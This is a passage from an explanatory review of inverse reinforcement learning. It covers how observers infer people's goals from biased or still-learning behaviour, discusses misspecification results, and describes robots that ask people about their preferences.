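One algorithm represented the planner as a neural network whose structure imitates value iteration. When some goals were known, the algorithm first trained the network to plan like the person, using 7,000 policies and their rewards. It then kept the network fixed and adjusted the unknown rewards in 1,000 other tasks until the network's output matched the person's policy. When no goals were known, the algorithm first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards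 together.

Shah and colleagues scored each inferred goal by planning perfectly for it and measuring how much of the available true reward this earned:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Network trained to plan perfectly | 67.0% |
| Network trained to plan as Boltzmann rationality assumes | 79.7% |
| Planner learned, some goals known | 89.5% |
| Planner learned, no goals known | About 85–86% |

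So learning the biases worked better than assuming either of the standard models. The method that was given no goals scored about zero without the initial training on a perfect planner, so it relied heavily on assuming near-optimal behaviour.

However, the network planned poorly. For people who planned perfectly, replacing it with an exact planning algorithm raised the score from 86.9% to 98.1%. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from poor planning outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. Their fuller results are more favourable to learning, because the exact algorithm averaged only 71.9% over all the simulated people, most of whom did not plan in the way it assumed.

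*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) avoids the planner. It trains a network on pairs of behaviour and known rewards to infer what someone wants directly from what they do. On the same grid-world test, the network scored close to the maximum for every type of simulated person.

They also tested it on a simulated robot arm, using some demonstrations that consistently reached for the wrong place and others with random movements. The network performed much better with consistent errors, however large, than with heavy noise. If a person always reaches ten centimetres too far to the left, an observer who has learned this can correct for it exactly, whereas random movements destroy information. In a harder task, the demonstrations only showed the arm reaching towards where an object should go, without picking it up. A robot trained on the inferred goal covered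 82% of the distance to its target on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true goal.

This requires a lot of data with known goals. In the main robot experiments, the network learned from 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with their rewards. The method also assumes that new people err in the same ways as those in the training data. Chan and colleagues point out that to record real people's behaviour together with the true reward, researchers would first have to know what the people wanted. They can assign a goal in a game, but not in daily life. Researchers could in principle use the BPD to simulate the training data instead, by drawing a goal and then a policy suited to it, but the network would then depend on the BPD's assumptions about which errors people make.

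### When the model of the person is wrong

Several mathematical results show which errors in the model distort the inferred goal. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that an observer who assumes perfect behaviour can tolerate no departure from it, while Boltzmann rationality can tolerate many. One of these is a wrong β. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it does not change how the inferred reward ranks the possible policies. The observer merely gets the scale of the reward wrong. (This assumes that the observer knows the policy exactly and may scale the reward freely. With few observations and a fixed list of goals, a β that is too high can do serious harm, as described earlier.)

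According to Schwarzer and colleagues' summary of the theory, Boltzmann rationality leads to the right behaviour only if the person takes the best action more often than any other. Systematic errors can break this condition. The commuter who takes the slow road nine days out of ten fails it, so further observation only makes the observer more certain of the wrong goal. None of the standard models can tolerate a mistake about how the person thinks the world works or how heavily they discount the future. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives exact conditions for how far behaviour may depart from the assumed model before the error in the inferred reward passes a given threshold.

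The best theoretical support for Laidlaw and Dragan's hope comes from *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. The paper's worst case, in which a tiny error in the model ruins the inferred goal, depends on a bias that affects exactly the actions the observer happened to record. Under a smoothness condition, the paper proves that

average squared error in the goal ≤ (2/c) × average D(person ‖ model).

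Here the goal is a list of numbers, D is the KL divergence between the person's action probabilities and the model's when the true goal is known, and c is a constant from the smoothness condition. Roughly, the condition requires that making an option more attractive never makes a person less likely to choose it. For a person with a fixed policy, D is the model's cross-entropy minus the lowest that any model could achieve. Better predictions with a known goal therefore lower the limit on the error when the goal is unknown.

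The theorem covers models that assign one policy to each goal, so it does not apply directly to the BPD. It also puts an upper limit on the error in the inferred goal, but does not show that better prediction always reduces that error. In Overcooked, some of the BPD's advantage came from predicting pauses, which probably reveal little about what a cook wants.

The paper also tested the idea on recordings of ten people playing Lunar Lander, where the unknown goal was the position of the landing pad. People often crashed before moving far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed good play could misjudge where they were heading. The observer's estimates of the pad's position improved steadily as the researchers moved its model from near-perfect play towards a clone of the players.

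A person's bias can make their goal easier to infer if the observer knows the bias. Chan and colleagues give the example of a driver who has to merge. A driver who plans well merges in the same way whether or not she likes to go fast, so an observer can't infer her preference from the manoeuvre. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake if she likes speed and stays in her lane if she doesn't. Chan and colleagues also tested different types of bias in small random environments. For all but one type, there was some strength of bias at which an observer who knew the bias inferred the goal better than from perfectly rational behaviour.

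### People who are still learning

Some errors disappear with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies what an observer can infer from the actions of someone who is still learning what is best, without seeing the rewards they receive. It notes that the BPD, like other earlier work, assumes a fixed policy.

The paper considers two kinds of learner. A *no-regret* learner may make any mistakes at first, but the average reward it loses per step must shrink towards zero. For a single repeated choice, the observer can find the best option by assuming that the learner's latest choice is the right one. If the learner loses at most f(T) in total over T steps, the observer's guesses lose at most f(T) + 1.

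But the observer cannot learn how much better the best option is. A commuter who settles on B behaves the same way whether B saves him one minute or twenty. The paper proves that no method can avoid this limitation in general.

The second kind of learner keeps making Boltzmann-style mistakes even once the estimated rewards are accurate. The paper proves that an observer can recover the missing values from how often this learner takes each action. For example, if β is 0.2 and such a commuter eventually takes B on 71% of mornings and A on 26%, B's reward exceeds A's by log(0.71 / 0.26) / 0.2, or about five minutes.

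Neither learner can have a permanent bad habit of the kind the BPD describes. A no-regret learner who takes A for years must do at least as well with A as with the alternative, so an observer using that model would treat any lasting habit as a preference. That would have been wrong for some London Underground travellers before the strike. The BPD allows for such habits but not for learning, and a model for inferring goals in daily life would need to allow for both.

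### Asking the person

An observer who can't tell a mistake from a preference can ask the person. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies a robot that learns a task from demonstrations, then shows the person pairs of possible movements and asks which they prefer. For example, someone teaching a robot to carry coffee might keep the cup away from a laptop but pay no attention to how close it passes to other people. The robot should not conclude that this distance doesn't matter.

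Merker and colleagues cite the BPD as an example of a richer model of human error, but do not use it. They assume that people choose by the Boltzmann formula, with a separate rationality coefficient for each feature of the task:

P(choosing a movement) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ × wᵢ × φᵢ)

In this formula, φᵢ measures a feature of the movement, such as the distance to the laptop, and wᵢ is how much the person cares about that feature. If βᵢ is zero, the person ignored the feature, however much they care about it.

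An earlier method identifies the neglected features by how much they vary across demonstrations. The robot keeps what it has learned about the other features, discards what it inferred about the neglected ones, and assumes that features irrelevant to the task have weights near zero. It then chooses the questions that should most reduce its remaining uncertainty. It can also tell the person which feature to focus on when answering.

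In simulation, discarding the misleading evidence improved the robot's choices over standard questioning by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. In a study with 12 people, both the corrected starting point and the explanations improved what the robot learned (p < 0.001 for each), and they worked better together than separately. The study gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so it does not show how well the whole method works when the robot has to find them itself.

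Consistent errors could be a particular problem for that step. If a person always carries the cup too close to a bystander, at nearly the same distance each time, their behaviour varies little, so the method could wrongly treat the habit as a careful choice.

The observer could learn more from asking the commuter a single question than from watching him for weeks. Suppose people's answers follow the Boltzmann formula with a weight of 2, and the commuter says he would rather have the quicker road. His answer favours "he prefers B" by 7.4 to 1. Under the BPD with k = 2, this slightly outweighs the four mornings on A, so the observer should probably tell him about route B. Under Boltzmann rationality, the odds would still be about 400 to 1 that he prefers A. The BPD with k = 10 would give nearly the same odds, and an assistant that relied on it would disregard his answer.
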